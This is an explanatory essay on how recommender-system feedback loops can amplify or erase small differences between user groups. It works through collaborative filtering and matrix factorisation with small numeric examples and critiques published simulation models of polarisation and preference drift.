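# How recommender feedback loops turn small differences between users into different content

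## How recommender systems learn from behaviour they have influenced

A recommender system is software that picks, from a catalogue too large to look through, the few items each person will see. Online shops use recommender systems to suggest products, music services to queue songs, and video and social platforms to fill feeds. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, 2019) cites a 2013 industry estimate that recommendations accounted for 75% of the films watched on Netflix and 35% of page views on Amazon.

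Most recommender systems record what people click, watch and buy, and use this data to predict what each person will want next. But people mostly click on what they are shown, which depends partly on earlier recommendations. Recommendations therefore influence the behaviour that the systems later learn from. Researchers call this cycle a feedback loop.

Suppose two groups of users start out almost identical, except that one clicks on slightly more sport. The feedback loop might widen that difference until the groups see mostly different content, or it might steer both towards the same popular items. It might also have little effect, with users ending up where their own choices would have taken them anyway. Each view has defenders, who disagree partly because they measure different things under the same name.

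### Collaborative filtering on a small table

Collaborative filtering recommends items to a user based on the recorded behaviour of other users who behaved similarly. It needs only a table of who did what, not a description of the items. In the small example below, 1 means that the person watched the video.

| | Bread baking | Knife sharpening | Football | Boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
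| Omar | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ines | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Karl | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Should Ruth see football or boxing next? The oldest approach looks for people like Ruth. Breese, Heckerman and Kadie (2013), in *Empirical Analysis of Predictive Algorithms for Collaborative Filtering*, a 1998 paper reposted in that year, describe a version that treats each row as a vector and takes the cosine of the angle between two rows. With ones and zeros, the cosine is the number of videos two people have both watched, divided by the square root of the product of their two totals. Ruth and Omar share two videos, so their similarity is 2/√(2×3), or 0.82. Ruth and Karl share one, which gives 0.41. Ruth and Ines share none. Each person then "votes" for what they watched, with a weight equal to their similarity to Ruth. Football collects votes from Omar and Karl and scores about 1.2. Boxing collects a useful vote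 only from Karl and scores about 0.4. (The full formula also corrects for each user's average vote, which matters more for star ratings than for ones and zeros.)

Searching for neighbours among millions of users is slow. In *Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Recommendation Algorithms* (2001), Sarwar, Karypis and colleagues compared the table's columns, which represent items, instead of its rows, which represent users. Relationships between items change slowly, so a system can compute them in advance. Omar and Karl both watched knife sharpening and football, so those two videos have a similarity of 2/√(3×3), or 0.67. Football and bread baking have a similarity of 0.41. Ruth watched both cooking videos, so football's score for her is 0.67 + 0.41, or about 1.1, before any rescaling. Boxing again scores about 0.4.

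Matrix factorisation drops the direct comparisons. It gives every user and every item an embedding, a short list of numbers, and chooses the numbers so that multiplying a user's list by an item's list, entry by entry, and adding up the results comes as close as possible to the observed table. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, write the predicted score of user $u$ for item $i$ as

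$$\hat r_{ui} = q_i^{\top} p_u$$

where $p_u$ is the user embedding and $q_i$ the item embedding. They mention 20 to 100 numbers per embedding as typical, and they add a penalty on large values so that the model doesn't simply memorise its data.

Two numbers for each user and video are enough for the table above. The best least-squares fit, without the penalty, gives Ruth (0.97, 0.97), football (0.60, −0.37) and boxing (0.37, −0.60). Ruth's score for football is therefore 0.97 × 0.60 − 0.97 × 0.37, about 0.22, and her score for boxing is −0.22. The cooking videos, bread (0.37, 0.60) and knives (0.60, 0.37), score close to 1. The second number is positive for cooking and negative for sport, although the fit used no topic labels. The first number is a rough popularity score, higher for the two videos with three viewers than for the two videos with two. Another family of methods, sequential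 recommendation, predicts the next item from the order of a user's most recent actions.

### From clicks to a ranked list

Ruth never rated anything. The 1s in her row are implicit feedback, which means the system inferred her preferences from behaviour such as clicks, purchases and viewing time. Hu, Koren and Volinsky built a television recommender on this kind of data alone in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*. They use $r$ for how much of a show a person watched, so 0.7 means 70% of it and 2 means twice through. Any $r$ above zero counts as a preference of 1, and anything else as 0. The amount watched affects only the confidence in that preference, which is $1 + 40r$. A show someone watched to 70% gets a confidence of 29, one they watched twice gets 81, and one they never watched gets 1.

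More viewing is therefore treated as stronger evidence that a person likes a show, but not as evidence that they like it more. Even this evidence can mislead because, as Hu and colleagues note, the viewer may be asleep or may have stayed on the channel after the previous programme. Shows with no recorded viewing matter more for the feedback loop, because a show the person never came across counts as a weak "no", just like one they saw advertised and avoided.

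Scores still have to become a feed. The usual rule is top-k: show the k items with the highest scores. If k is 1, Ruth sees football every time and boxing never, although the scores were only 0.22 and −0.22. A system can also draw items at random, with better odds for higher scores. A common formula is the softmax,

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

where $s_i$ is the score of item $i$ and $\tau$, the temperature, sets how much chance enters. Between her two unwatched videos, Ruth would get football 61% of the time at a temperature of 1, and 99% of the time at 0.1. So the ranking rule alone, before any loop has run, can turn a modest difference in scores into a nearly total difference in exposure, meaning what a user is shown. Simulations often mix the two rules. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, give each simulated user a top-20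 list, from which the user picks with a probability proportional to score.

Finally, the model has to learn from the new behaviour. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) describes two ways of retraining a factorisation model. An engineer can refit the whole model on old and new data together, or hold some embeddings fixed, such as those for all the items, and update the rest. Barlacchi and colleagues retrain once per simulated month. After the first year, they keep only the latest twelve months of interactions and the initial data.

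### Once round the loop

The 2020 survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* divides the feedback loop into three stages: the system recommends items to users, collects data on what they do, and trains a new model on that data.

Ruth opens the app and finds football at the top and no boxing on the screen. She watches the football, perhaps out of mild curiosity, and the zero for football in her row becomes a one. At the next retraining, her row is identical to Omar's. Her similarity to Karl has risen from 0.41 to 0.67, and her similarity to Ines from zero to 0.41. Karl and Ines both watched boxing, so under the user-to-user method Ruth's boxing score rises from about 0.4 to about 1.1. Accepting one suggestion has more than doubled the score of a different item, although her taste for boxing hasn't changed. Whether steps like this add up to a growing gap between users depends on conditions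 that a table this small can't determine.

The new football entry in the log would also look the same whether Ruth sought out football unprompted or watched it only because it was shown to her. Chaney and colleagues call this problem algorithmic confounding. A user's preferences influence the current click both directly and indirectly, through past clicks and the recommendations they produced.

Logs of user behaviour are a biased sample of taste even without recommendations. Breese and colleagues pointed out that people tend to vote on items they have accessed, and to access items they expect to like. A recommender adds a further selection that depends on its own past. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) describes this formally, with the data from each round depending on the data from every earlier round. Random recommendations would break that dependence,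 but they would be less useful to the people receiving them.

The confounding also affects new models. *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (2021) reports an earlier experiment by Jadidinejad and colleagues, who found a strong correlation between the system that collected a set of logs and any new model trained or tested on them. If the old system favoured popular items, its logs over-represent them, and a new model that also favours popular items will look accurate.

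Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, argue that people's intrinsic preferences can be recovered after recommendations have influenced their ratings, using a single snapshot of the ratings table with no record of timing. Their result depends on assumptions about how recommendations enter the table, which are hard to check from the table itself. Chaney and colleagues more modestly advise logging what the system recommended alongside what people did.

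### Narrow feeds, similar users and gaps between groups

Arguments about what the loop does to people tend to blur three quantities.

- **Variety within one user's feed.** The Gini coefficient measures how unevenly a feed is spread over a list of items. If $w_i$ is the number of times item $i$ appears, $n$ the number of items and $\bar w$ the average, then $G = \sum_i \sum_j |w_i - w_j| \,/\, (2n^2\bar w)$. Zero means a perfectly even spread, and higher values mean a narrower feed.
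- **Similarity between users.** The Jaccard overlap of two users is the number of items that both have seen, divided by the number that at least one of them has seen. It runs from 0 to 1.
- **The between-group gap.** This is the share of one group's exposure that goes to some kind of content, minus the other group's share, in percentage points.

In this example, Ruth and Omar form a cooking group, and Ines and Karl form a sport group. Each person gets twelve recommendations a day, and both members of a group see the same feed. The counts below are for bread, knives, football and boxing, in that order. The loop might lead to either of two outcomes from the same starting point.

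| | Cooking group | Sport group | Gini of each feed | Jaccard across groups | Gap in sport share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4, 4, 4, 0 | 0, 4, 4, 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 33 points |
| Same mix | 0, 6, 6, 0 | 0, 6, 6, 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 points |
| Different mix | 0, 9, 3, 0 | 0, 3, 9, 0 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 50 points |

In both outcomes, every feed narrows and users become more alike by the Jaccard measure, but the gap between groups disappears in one and grows by half in the other. Jaccard overlap doesn't reflect this difference because it depends only on whether an item appeared, not how often. Overlap can therefore rise in a simulation while the gap between groups grows.

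The Gini coefficient also depends on which items are included. Barlacchi and colleagues compute each user's coefficient only over items that user has consumed at least once. By that method, the "same mix" feed scores zero both before and after a third of its videos disappear, so the table above uses a fixed list and includes items with a count of zero. Chaney and colleagues pool all users' consumption and compute the coefficient on the total, which measures how far popular items dominate the catalogue.

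Narrowing and convergence have occurred together in simulations built on real data. Barlacchi and colleagues started from Amazon purchase records and ran their feedback loop for 24 simulated months. Individual consumption became steadily more uneven, while the average overlap between users rose. With listening records from the music site Last.fm, individual consumption also became more uneven, but overlap hardly changed. The individual trend appeared at every level of reliance on recommendations, including none, which is a reason for caution in attributing it to the recommender.

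In the simulation by Aridor and colleagues, recommendation widened each user's range but still made users more alike. A shift that all users share does not necessarily bring them closer together. *Between-User Collapse Under Popularity-Biased Feedback* (2026) makes this distinction for user embeddings. For example, if everyone's sport share rises by ten percentage points, the gap between the groups stays the same.

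In public debate, people usually describe all of this with two terms. Someone is in a "filter bubble", a term the activist Eli Pariser popularised in 2011, when personalised selection has cut them off from material outside their existing interests or views. An "echo chamber" is a setting in which people mostly hear their own opinions repeated, often because they chose whom to listen to.

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure a filter bubble. Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, define it as how far users differ from one another in their average consumption, divided by how varied each user's own consumption is. Aridor and colleagues define it as consumption from an ever narrower part of the catalogue. If people watch whatever they see, the filter bubble in the "same mix" row has grown stronger by Aridor and colleagues' definition, because everyone's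 range has shrunk, but has vanished by the ratio, because the groups no longer differ. An exposure gap does not depend on either definition. It is a difference between two percentages, which anyone with a record of the feeds can compute without assuming anything about whether seeing something changes what a person believes.

### Amplification and persistence

Amplification occurs when the gap in exposure between two groups is larger than the gap in behaviour that produced it. Suppose group A chooses sport 52% of the time and group B 48%, and the platform then fills 60% of A's feed and 40% of B's with sport. The gap has grown from 4 percentage points in behaviour to 20 in exposure, an amplification factor of 5. This factor is unstable when the behavioural gap is close to zero, so it should be reported with both gaps in percentage points.

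The behavioural gap is difficult to measure because it has to come from choices that the loop hasn't yet influenced, perhaps those in a user's first sessions or during a period of random recommendations. If an analyst measures it later, when A clicks on sport 59% of the time and B 41%, the gap is 18 points and the factor falls to about 1.1. The amplification seems to have gone, but the factor has fallen because the difference in clicks has grown almost as large as the difference in feeds.

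Persistence is how much of an exposure gap remains after the behaviour that caused it has stopped. If the gap is 20 points when the two groups begin to behave alike and 5 points a month later, persistence at one month is 0.25. A value near 1 would mean that the gap lasts without the original difference, and a value above 1 would mean that it has kept growing. A retraining window like the twelve-month one in the simulation by Barlacchi and colleagues eventually drops the old clicks from the data. The gap may not close on the same schedule, because the old clicks shaped later recommendations, and people's responses to those are still inside the window.

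## The case that collaborative filtering enlarges small differences

The feedback loop drives two groups apart only if each round widens the gap between them. Ranking tends to widen it by favouring whatever is slightly ahead. But collaborative filtering also bases each group's feed partly on the other group's behaviour, which narrows the gap. A model with two groups and two items shows how these effects balance.

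### Two groups and two items

Group 1 gives item A 52% of its clicks and item B 48%. Group 2 gives A 48% and B 52%, so the behavioural gap is 4 percentage points. Ranking turns a click share $p$ into a share of recommendations:

$$S(p) = \frac{p^{\beta}}{p^{\beta} + (1-p)^{\beta}}$$

This is the softmax rule with $\log p$ as the score and $1/\beta$ as the temperature. If $\beta$ is 1, recommendations match clicks. If $\beta$ is above 1, they exaggerate any lead, and if it is very large, the recommender in effect always recommends the leading option.

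The system computes a share $w$ of each group's recommendations from that group's own clicks, and the rest from the other group's. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two groups' click shares for A, then A's share of group 1's next feed is

$$x_1' = w\,S(x_1) + (1-w)\,S(x_2)$$

and group 2's feed follows the same formula with the groups swapped. Assume for now that people click on items in proportion to how often they see them, so that this round's feed becomes next round's clicks.

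With $\beta = 1.5$ and $w = 0.9$, ranking raises Group 1's share of A from 52% to 53.0% and lowers Group 2's from 48% to 47.0%. Each group's feed gives 90% weight to its own ranked share and 10% to the other group's, so Group 1's feed is 52.4% A and Group 2's is 47.6% A. The gap between the groups has grown from 4 points to 4.8.

Close to 50%, the curve $S$ has a slope of $\beta$, so $S(\tfrac12 + d) \approx \tfrac12 + \beta d$. Putting this into the two formulas and subtracting one from the other gives

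$$x_1' - x_2' \approx (2w-1)\,\beta\,(x_1 - x_2)$$

Adding them instead shows that the distance between the two groups' average and 50% grows by a factor of $\beta$ each round, whatever $w$ is. Mixing the groups' data shrinks the difference between the groups but doesn't affect a leaning they share.

| Share from own group, $w$ | Multiplier per round | Gap after 1 round | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
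| 1 | 1.5 | 6.0 points | 29.5 | 98 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 4.8 points | 9.9 | 23 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 3.6 points | 2.4 | 1.4 |

With $\beta = 1.5$, the gap grows only if a group's own clicks supply more than about 83% of its feed. If they supply 90% ($w = 0.9$), the gap levels off at about 67 points, because a tenth of each feed still comes from the other group's clicks.

If the two groups together lean towards A, the gap between them can widen and then shrink. When they start at 53% and 49%, which is the same 4-point gap around an average slightly above 50%, the gap at $w = 0.9$ rises to about 13 points by round 8. It then falls to 9 by round 10, when A fills 93% of group 1's feed and 84% of group 2's, and both groups are heading towards seeing only A. An observer would therefore report divergence at round 8 but homogenisation after waiting longer.

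Qin (2023), in *Interacting urn models with strong reinforcement*, proves similar results for a random version of this process. Each group has an urn of black and red balls. At every step it draws from its own urn with probability $1-p$, or from both urns pooled with probability $p$, and adds a ball of the drawn colour to its own urn. The odds of drawing a colour depend on the number of balls of that colour raised to a power, which corresponds to $\beta$. Setting $p = 2(1-w)$ gives the same multiplier as above, and the urns can settle at mirror-image mixtures only if that multiplier exceeds 1. If the power is exactly 1, any pooling eventually brings the urns to the same proportions. If the power is above 1 but pooling keeps the multiplier at or below 1, one colour takes over both urns. If pooling is weak enough, a lasting split is possible but not certain.

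The numbers in the table illustrate a mechanism and are not estimates for any platform. Real systems also don't have a fixed $w$. In user-to-user collaborative filtering, the weight on other people's behaviour depends on how similar those people are to the user, so $w$ rises as the groups separate. If each group is a single row of click shares, the cosine similarity between 52/48 and 48/52 is 0.997. With weights proportional to similarity, $w$ is then 0.501, the multiplier is about 0.002, and the gap almost disappears in one round. At 90/10 against 10/90, the similarity is 0.22 and $w$ is 0.82.

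So a system that knew only these two items would erase a small difference but reduce a large one much less. Real groups also differ in many other things they watch. If the people who slightly prefer A share few other videos with the people who slightly prefer B, the system already treats the two groups as dissimilar, so $w$ is high from the start and the small difference can grow. In that case, the large differences elsewhere in their histories keep the small one from being erased.

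### From two groups to a population

Bellina, Castellano and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of Collaborative–Filtering based Recommendation Algorithms on Opinion Polarization*, let the similarities set the weights. Their model has $N$ users and $M$ items, and every user starts with the same record. At each step the simulation picks one user at random, and that user clicks on an item. The probability that the click comes from user $u$ and lands on item $i$ is

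$$R_{ui} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{v} \frac{s_{uv}^{\alpha}}{\sum_{k} s_{uk}^{\alpha}} \cdot \frac{r_{vi}^{\beta}}{\sum_{j} r_{vj}^{\beta}}$$

Here $r_{vi}$ counts user $v$'s clicks on item $i$, and $s_{uv}$ is the cosine similarity between the records of users $u$ and $v$. The last fraction applies the sharpening rule to $v$'s history. The fraction before it is $v$'s weight in $u$'s recommendations, and a larger $\alpha$ concentrates the weight on the users most similar to $u$. Users also count as their own neighbours, with a similarity of 1.

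The long-run outcome depends on whether each exponent is above or below 1.

- **Disorder** ($\beta < 1$): every user ends up clicking on all items equally.
- **Consensus** ($\beta > 1$, $\alpha < 1$): all users end up on the same single item.
- **Polarisation** ($\beta > 1$, $\alpha > 1$): users split into camps, each fixed on a different item.

The threshold at $\beta = 1$ has the same cause as in the two-group model: ranking exaggerates a lead only when $\beta$ is above 1. The threshold at $\alpha = 1$ comes from stray clicks. If the members of two camps click on their own camp's item except for a small fraction $\epsilon$ of the time, the similarity between members of opposite camps is roughly proportional to $\epsilon$, so the other camp's influence on a user's feed is roughly proportional to $\epsilon^{\alpha}$. When $\alpha$ is above 1 and $\epsilon$ is small, that influence is weaker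 than the stray clicking that produced it, and the camps become purer. When $\alpha$ is below 1, the influence is stronger than the stray clicking, and the smaller camp merges into the larger.

Consensus remains a stable outcome even above both thresholds, but in a large population it becomes very unlikely. If $\alpha$ is infinite, each user settles on an item independently, and they all choose the same one with probability $M^{1-N}$. For ten users and ten items, that is one in a billion.

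In this model, the loop drives users who start out identical into camps with nothing in common, but it does not enlarge mild differences between people with long records. Bellina and colleagues show in an appendix that when everyone's clicks are spread almost evenly, all similarities between users are so close to 1 that the system can barely tell them apart. Individual deviations from the average then fade, and only the shared leaning grows.

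The camps come from the first few clicks. Each user's starting record is worth about one click, spread over all the items, so the first real click makes up about half of the record. With 500 items, two users whose first clicks differ have a similarity of only about 0.006 from then on. The model is therefore better evidence about new users, whose chance early clicks the system treats as preferences, than about established users who differ by a few percentage points.

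The boundary at $\beta = 1$ behaves differently from the regions on either side. If $\alpha$ is also very large, each user behaves like a Pólya urn, a model in which a ball is drawn at random and returned with another of the same colour. The expected proportions never change, but early draws change the actual proportions a lot and later ones hardly at all, so each urn settles at its own random mixture. With two colours and one ball of each to start, every final mixture is equally likely. If one group of such users started with 52% of one colour and another with 48%, the gap between the groups would stay at 4 points on average, although any two individuals might finish far apart.

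Bellina and colleagues regard this boundary as the best place to run a recommender, because users get different recommendations without getting stuck on one item. They point out that the standard user-to-user formula, with both exponents equal to 1, lies on the boundary. But the formula only produces scores. A top-k list built from those scores favours the highest-scoring items far more than $\beta = 1$ would, so a system that uses the standard formula can still behave like one well above the threshold.

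They also compared the model with listening records from last.fm, using samples of 1,000 to 5,000 users and the 500 or 1,000 most popular artists. They fixed $\beta$ at 1 because the real play counts were widely spread, and $\alpha$ between about 1.7 and 2 fitted best. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, the model scored 0.88 to 0.93 for the distribution of play counts and 0.93 to 0.96 for similarities between users. It scored only 0.59 to 0.73 for the popularity of artists, but a plain urn model scored lower, at 0.29 to 0.50.

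A match between distributions is weak evidence about their cause. The simulated listeners have no tastes of their own, so the loop is the model's only explanation for the variety in the data. Real listeners who liked different artists would also produce a wide spread of play counts, even without the loop. Bellina and colleagues list personal preferences and last.fm's social network among the features they left out.

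Even in models with no outside influences, collaborative filtering can produce either consensus or polarisation, depending on the algorithm. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a study by De Marzo and colleagues in which user-to-user filtering brought a simulated population to consensus, while matrix factorisation polarised it.

### Why memory sets the pace

The two-group model discards all earlier clicks after each round. A system that keeps everything changes much more slowly, because one more click hardly alters a long record. In the model by Bellina and colleagues, a user's click share $\hat r$ for an item moves on average according to

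$$\frac{d\hat r}{dt} \approx \frac{\text{share recommended} - \hat r}{t + M r_0}$$

where $t$ is the number of clicks the user has made and $M r_0$ is the small weight of the starting record. Suppose that users depend only on their own histories. A small deviation $\epsilon$ from an even spread then changes at the rate $(\beta - 1)\epsilon/(t + M r_0)$. The solution is a power law,

$$\epsilon \propto (t + M r_0)^{\beta - 1}$$

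so with $\beta = 1.5$ a gap grows with the square root of the length of the record. Qin's urns move in the same shrinking steps, of size $1/n$ after $n$ draws.

If the system uses only about the latest $T$ clicks, the denominator stays at $T$ instead of growing, and the deviation increases exponentially, as $e^{(\beta-1)t/T}$. Between a user's 100th and 1,000th click, a small gap grows about threefold if the system uses all past clicks. If it uses only about the latest 100, the gap grows about 90-fold, as long as it stays small enough for the approximation to hold. When the multiplier is below 1, using only recent clicks likewise makes a gap close faster.

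Bellina and colleagues leave limited memory to future work, although recommenders in use often favour recent behaviour.

### Users can do the sharpening too

A $\beta$ above 1 may also have sources other than ranking. *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization* (Dandekar, Goel and Lee, 2012) first shows that if people repeatedly average their opinions with those of their contacts, disagreement between contacts never increases, even if everyone listens almost entirely to people like themselves. Listening mostly to similar people can slow agreement, but pushing people apart requires another mechanism.

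Their model adds biased assimilation, the tendency to accept evidence that fits one's existing view and to scrutinise evidence that doesn't, with a strength set by a parameter $b$. In the case of two mirror-image groups, links within a group are $h$ times as likely as links between groups. The groups move to opposite extremes if $b$ is at least 1, reach consensus if $b$ is below $2/(h+1)$, and settle into a stable disagreement in between. When $h$ is 9, this middle range runs from 0.2 to 1.

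Dandekar and colleagues applied the same idea to recommenders, in a model of people who own red and blue books. One of their algorithms, a simplified form of item-based collaborative filtering, picks a random book that the user owns and recommends the one most similar to it, which in the model has the same colour. Someone whose shelf is 52% red therefore gets a red recommendation 52% of the time. If they have no bias, and so accept both colours equally often, their shelf stays 52% red. Another algorithm always recommends the book with the highest overall score. For the same person that book is always red, so their shelf turns redder even though they have no bias.

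Biased users change the result for the item-based method. If a user accepts a red book with probability $x$ and a blue one with probability $1-x$, where $x$ is the red share of the shelf, then the red share of accepted books is

$$\frac{x^2}{x^2 + (1-x)^2}$$

This is the sharpening curve $S$ with $\beta = 2$, which turns 52% into 54%. So the same amplification can come from a ranking rule acting on indifferent users or from a neutral rule acting on biased users. A log of accepted items alone would not show which of the two produced it.

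### When tastes move towards the feed

So far the system has changed what people see and click on, but the argument holds even if their likes and dislikes stay the same. With preference drift, exposure changes those likes and dislikes too.

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, give one of the simplest versions. A user's preferences are a vector $p$ of length 1, an item is another vector $q$ of length 1, and the user's liking for the item is the product $p^{\top}q$. After each recommendation, the new preference points in the direction of

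$$p + \eta\,(p^{\top}q)\,q$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. A user who likes the item moves towards it, and a user who dislikes it moves away. Imagine two users whose preferences stand at 89 and 91 degrees to the same item, so that one is very slightly for it and the other very slightly against. If both see it repeatedly, one ends up fully aligned with it and the other pointing in exactly the opposite direction. With $\eta = 0.1$, the favourable user takes 85 recommendations to come within 1 degree of the item. If the steps instead shrink as $1/(t+1)$, as they would for someone who averages over everything they have seen, it takes about 3,300. Human memory sets the pace here in the same way as the system's memory did above.

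The two users in this example drift apart even though they see identical content, so drift can happen without personalisation. A recommender adds to the drift by choosing items each user already leans towards.

### The model by Kalimeris and colleagues

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) combine drift with matrix factorisation in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*. The system computes the usual score $s = u^{\top}x$, where $u$ is the user embedding and $x$ is an item embedding that stays fixed. It predicts that the user will like the item with probability $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. It chooses what to show with a softmax over the scores, observes whether the user likes it, and updates $u$ to reduce its prediction error.

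The user's real probability of liking an item differs slightly from the prediction:

$$\pi(x) = \sigma(s) + \gamma\, a(s)\, K s\, e^{-s^2}$$

The parameter $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, measures how easily the user is swayed, $K$ is a constant of about 2.33, and $a(s)$ is a scaling factor that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The added term has the same sign as the item's score and shrinks for extreme scores, where the user already has a firm opinion. For example, with $\gamma = 0.5$ and a score of 0.1, the system predicts a 52.5% chance of a like, but the real chance is about 58%.

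The system therefore discovers that it has underestimated a mild preference, and raises the score. But the formula defines the user's real preference relative to the current score, so the preference moves up as well, and the system has underestimated it again. In expectation, each correction has the form

$$u_{t+1} = \Big(I + \sum_x c_x\, x x^{\top}\Big) u_t$$

with every $c_x$ positive. As long as the items vary along every dimension of the embedding, this matrix stretches every vector, so the length of $u$ increases at each step. The only resting point is a user vector of zero, meaning no preferences at all, and the slightest preference moves the user away from it.

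A longer vector usually means more extreme scores, but not necessarily for every item. Kalimeris and colleagues state that each non-zero score keeps its sign and grows in size if the item features are uncorrelated and equally scaled. Their proof treats the matrix $X^{\top}X$ as the identity, which these conditions guarantee only if there are as many features as items. Real catalogues have far more items than features. In an example with two features, a user at (1, 0), a softmax temperature of 1 and items at roughly (0.70, 0.57), (−0.70, 0.43) and (0.14, −0.70), the conditions hold, but the third item's positive score falls at the first step.

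The broader claim about extremes therefore rests on the simulations. These used 100,000 artificial items, as well as film ratings from MovieLens and song ratings from Yahoo, with 50 heavy raters from each. In every setting the user vector kept growing. The average chance of a like rose towards 1 for items with positive scores and fell towards 0 for the rest. Recommendations concentrated on the items that had matched the user best at the start. They did so faster when the ranking was steeper, and more easily swayed users moved further.

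### Rare content

Based on one of these simulations, Kalimeris and colleagues claim that the loop can steadily show a user more of a type of content that makes up only 1% of a catalogue. They gave 99% of the items feature values between −1 and 0.8, and the remaining 1% values between 0.8 and 1. The rare items stood for problematic material, which a detector would score highly. The probability of recommending a rare item rose throughout the simulation, even when these items made up only 0.1% of the catalogue. Ordinary items that resembled the rare ones became more likely to be recommended early on, which then raised the probability of recommending the rare ones.

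In *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (2021), a plain-language account of the work, Bhagat and colleagues make the result conditional on the user having some initial affinity for the content. In the simulation that affinity was considerable. Every entry of the user's starting vector was positive, as was every feature of a rare item. If the 15 entries averaged 0.15, a rare item would start with a score of about 2, compared with about −0.2 for a typical ordinary item. The paper's appendix describes the rare items' initial scores as very high. The simulation therefore shows that low prevalence does not protect a user who already matches the content closely, but not that the loop would lead a slightly curious user to be shown mostly such material.

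Data on actual tastes suggest that the average user doesn't start from such a close match. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) compares the share of items with content warnings in people's histories with the share in their recommendations. On film data, a matrix-factorisation recommender suggested a smaller share of these items than users' histories contained. Recommending the most popular items amplified warnings for blood and gore the most. The comparison covers a single set of recommendations, without a feedback loop or drift, and an average can hide a minority of users who receive much more. Still, it doesn't support the idea that factorisation favours sensitive content by default.

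### Drift without collaborative filtering

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) had already studied how far drift alone could go in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*. They model a single user whose interest in each item is a number that can rise or fall without limit. They call interest weakly degenerate if it eventually passes any bound, even if it later comes back, and strongly degenerate if it tends to plus or minus infinity.

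Weak degeneracy requires only that interest always has some chance of rising further when it is above a certain level, and some chance of falling further when it is below that level. A random walk driven by coin tosses meets this condition, although it has no tendency to reinforce anything. Strong degeneracy, the result that matters for lasting divergence, also requires that steps have a maximum size and that, once interest is far enough from zero, the average step moves it further from zero by at least a fixed amount.

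Their simulation offers the user five items at a time from a pool of 100. A click changes interest in an item by a small step, and the absence of a click changes it by the same amount in the other direction. They compared five recommenders:

- one that chose at random;
- an "oracle" that knew the user's current interests exactly;
- an "optimal oracle" that knew which interests would grow fastest;
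- two standard learning algorithms that balance exploiting known favourites with exploring other items.

The optimal oracle drove interests to extremes fastest, followed by the ordinary oracle and the two learning algorithms. Random recommendation was slowest but did not stop the process. Adding some random noise to the oracle sped up the process, because the noise helped the oracle find items whose appeal grew quickly. The most effective remedy was combining a growing catalogue with continual exploration, so that no item had to appear repeatedly.

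Jiang and colleagues state that interest in every simulated item must diverge to infinity. But they drew the step sizes from between −0.01 and 0.01, and when the step is negative, clicking on an item reduces interest in it. So for about half the items, high interest leads to clicks that lower it again, and the condition for strong degeneracy fails.

Kalimeris and colleagues object that Jiang and colleagues treat items as independent, so a user's reaction to one item carries no information about similar ones. This assumption removes the central idea of collaborative filtering. Kalimeris and colleagues' model links items through shared features, but it still follows one user at a time and keeps item embeddings fixed. Other users' clicks therefore don't affect the user's feed once the simulation has begun, which is equivalent to setting $w = 1$ in the two-group model. Neither paper tests whether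 drift can outpace the mixing of groups.

### Fixed tastes and moving tastes

Amplification can produce the same feeds whether users' tastes stay fixed or drift, but what users would choose for themselves differs between the two cases. Suppose a user who originally chose sport 52% of the time has been watching 90% sport because the feed was 90% sport. Given an even choice, the user would return to 52% if their tastes were fixed, but some of the change would remain if their tastes had drifted.

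*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) contains a case study of two groups of users in which the result depended on whether recommendations changed users' opinions. When each new opinion was a blend of the old one and the recommended content, the users polarised and the initial difference between the groups grew. When opinions stayed fixed and the loop only updated the system's information about them, the system's errors about the second group shrank almost to zero. A feedback loop can therefore also correct a mistaken difference between groups.

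The fixed-taste models are most vulnerable on outside influences. In the two-group model, people have no source of behaviour except the feed. Suppose instead that a share $c$ of their clicks follows the feed and the rest reflects a constant taste, with an original gap of $g_0$ between the groups. While the gap is small, it settles at

$$g = \frac{(1-c)\,g_0}{1 - c\,(2w-1)\,\beta}$$

provided that $c(2w-1)\beta$ is below 1. With $c = 0.5$, $\beta = 1.5$ and no mixing between groups, a 4-point gap in taste becomes an 8-point gap in clicks and a 12-point gap in exposure, and then stops growing. Runaway growth requires the feed to determine more than two thirds of clicks. With $w = 0.9$, the gap in clicks reaches only 5 points when half of them follow the feed. Constant tastes therefore turn an explosive process into a bounded one over much of the range, though the exposure gap can still be several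 times the original.

Theoretical thresholds may also be far from the settings that working systems use. *Between-User Collapse Under Popularity-Biased Feedback* derives a threshold for the opposite effect, in which differences between user embeddings collapse. In its experiments, usable settings were well outside the region of strong collapse.

The problem with the drift models is that their outcome is close to their assumption. Kalimeris and colleagues assume that a user always likes a positively scored item a little more than the system predicts, and Dean and Morgenstern assume that liking an item always moves a user towards it. Preferences unsurprisingly grow under such rules. The mathematics shows that even a weak tendency of this kind leaves no stable resting point, but it cannot show that people have the tendency. The Facebook experiment in the paper by Kalimeris and colleagues tested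 a remedy, not the drift rule. Jiang and colleagues tested their theory on MovieLens ratings and got inconclusive results that depended on how they measured interest.

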